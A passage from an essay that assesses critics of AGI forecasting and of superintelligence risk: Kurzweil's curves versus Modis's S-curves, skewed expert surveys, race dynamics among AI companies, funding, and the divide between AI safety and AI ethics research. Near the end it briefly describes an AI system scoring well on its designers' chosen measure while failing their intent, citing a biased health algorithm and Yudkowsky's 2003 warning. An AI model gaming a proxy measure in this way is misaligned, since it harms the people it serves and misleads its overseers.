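The long quarrel between Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis shows how little people can settle from the data alone. Modis supplied many of the figures that Kurzweil used in *The Singularity Is Near*, but saw S-curves where Kurzweil saw exponential growth. The two curves are almost impossible to tell apart early on, since an S-curve that has climbed to a tenth of its ceiling is only about 10 per cent below the exponential curve that matches its start. Modis's method has also produced wrong forecasts. In 2005 he expected internet use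 to level off at around 72 per cent of the population, but about 92 per cent of Americans are now online.

Fisher and Severini also distrust the surveys of experts that Bostrom used in *Superintelligence* instead of Kurzweil's curves. The response rate was only 31 per cent, and about 68 per cent of those who answered came from conferences that the survey's creators had run. With so few replies, the results could be heavily skewed. Suppose researchers are evenly split on whether human-level AI is coming soon, and 50 per cent of the believers reply but only 12 per cent of the doubters. The response rate would be 31 per cent, and four out of five answers would come from believers.

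Their criticism of the curves and the surveys is convincing, but they treat too many questions as ones that evidence can't address. Writing in January 2025, they cited the economist Daron Acemoglu's doubt that AI trained on human behaviour would do better than humans. AI has since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, and a reader can check a proof without deciding what intelligence is. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed is evidence on whether new ideas can outpace the obstacles to progress, at least for one company over a short period.

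Fisher and Severini's most important argument is that believing AGI is inevitable can lead people to build it. In a hypothetical case, ten companies would all prefer a world without AGI, but the founders of one are sure that somebody will build it, so they start. Another company will build if one rival does, another if two do, and so on, until all ten are building. If the first company's founders had been less sure, none of the ten would have started.

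The real race is more complicated, but Altman followed this reasoning in his 2015 email to Musk. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) identifies the same belief, that technology is an unstoppable force, as the foundation of a wider doctrine among AI executives. Belief can start a race, but it doesn't guarantee success. Alchemists believed for centuries that they could make gold, and they never did.

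### What an idea's origin can prove

The general reply to all these charges is that an idea's origin does not settle whether it is true. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a Belgian priest, proposed that the universe had begun as a single "primeval atom". Some physicists suspected him of bringing Genesis into science. After radio astronomers reported faint radiation left over from the early universe in 1965, most physicists accepted what is now called the Big Bang.

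*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the critics Gebru and Torres's own language about false paradises to Christian and political writing of the early and mid-twentieth century. If embarrassing origins were enough to refute an argument, the critics' argument might be refuted too.

The worry about superintelligence also has more than one source. Turing and Good described machines outgrowing human control decades before the Extropians existed. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make today's AI possible, left Google in May 2023 over fears about where AI was leading. He is weaker evidence of an independent origin than Turing or Good, because Bostrom's book had been famous for almost a decade by then. But he had spent his career building neural networks, and one of his reasons for concern was technical. Many copies of a digital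 model can share what each has learned almost instantly, which human brains cannot do.

Hinton has also attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to temperament rather than technical knowledge, and his own fears to being "mildly depressed".

The origins of a claim matter more when people have to take somebody's word for it. Lemaître's religion was irrelevant because other physicists could check his equations, but nobody can yet check a claim about what a superintelligence would want. People who rely on experts for the answer have good reason to ask who chose those experts, who paid them, and whether they ever had to defend their views to people who did not already share their premises.

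### Whose worries counted

The charges are better evidence of why some people got attention than of who was right. Gebru and Torres list eight current or former billionaires, including Musk, Thiel, Tallinn and Andreessen, and say they have put tens of billions of dollars into the bundle. These billionaires disagree a lot about AI. Andreessen invests in AI companies, for example, while Tallinn funds warnings about them. Still, few people with other concerns about AI had donors on anything like that scale.

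Access to governments followed a similar pattern. In late May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a statement, signed by Hinton and many others, that compared the risk of extinction from AI with nuclear war. Less than two weeks later António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, repeated the comparison and proposed steps towards global rules. Fisher and Severini complain that he presented it as the view of "scientists and experts", even though experts were deeply divided.

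Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, tried to measure which harms researchers study. They used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences by title and abstract. Papers on AI safety rose from about 35 in 2020 (0.5 per cent of that year's papers) to about 1,300 in 2025 (6.4 per cent), overtaking papers on AI ethics. Only 11 per cent of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 per cent of the ethics papers. Eight of 2,182 safety papers mentioned race.

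Part of the gap between 11 and 78 per cent comes from how Silva and Oduro sorted the papers. They defined ethics research as work on harms to people and groups, and safety research as work on controlling highly capable systems, and they put each paper in only one category. A paper about a chatbot that treats black users worse would normally count as ethics, however dangerous its authors thought the chatbot was. The growth of safety research is harder to attribute to the sorting, although it does not prove that ethics research shrank.

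The same priorities appear in AI companies' own rules. Most of their safety frameworks cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but set no level of discrimination at which the company must act. Silva and Oduro name Nvidia and Cohere as exceptions.

Some people who fear extinction defend this order of priorities. When an interviewer asked Max Tegmark in 2023 about dangers such as biometric surveillance, he replied that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". That would justify putting extinction first if the risk were high and people could work on only one problem, but it doesn't justify neglecting surveillance in the meantime. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) reports a harsher explanation from AI ethics researchers, who say extinction worries the elite because other harms from AI are unlikely to reach them.

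Despite their quarrel, the two fields have raised concerns about the same kind of failure. Silva and Oduro cite, among other harms, an American health algorithm that referred too few black patients for extra care. Its designers wanted to find the sickest patients but trained it to predict how much each patient would cost, and the health system had been spending less on black patients than on equally ill white ones. Yudkowsky had warned Hibbard in 2003 that a superintelligence could likewise do well on the measure its designers chose while failing to do what they wanted.
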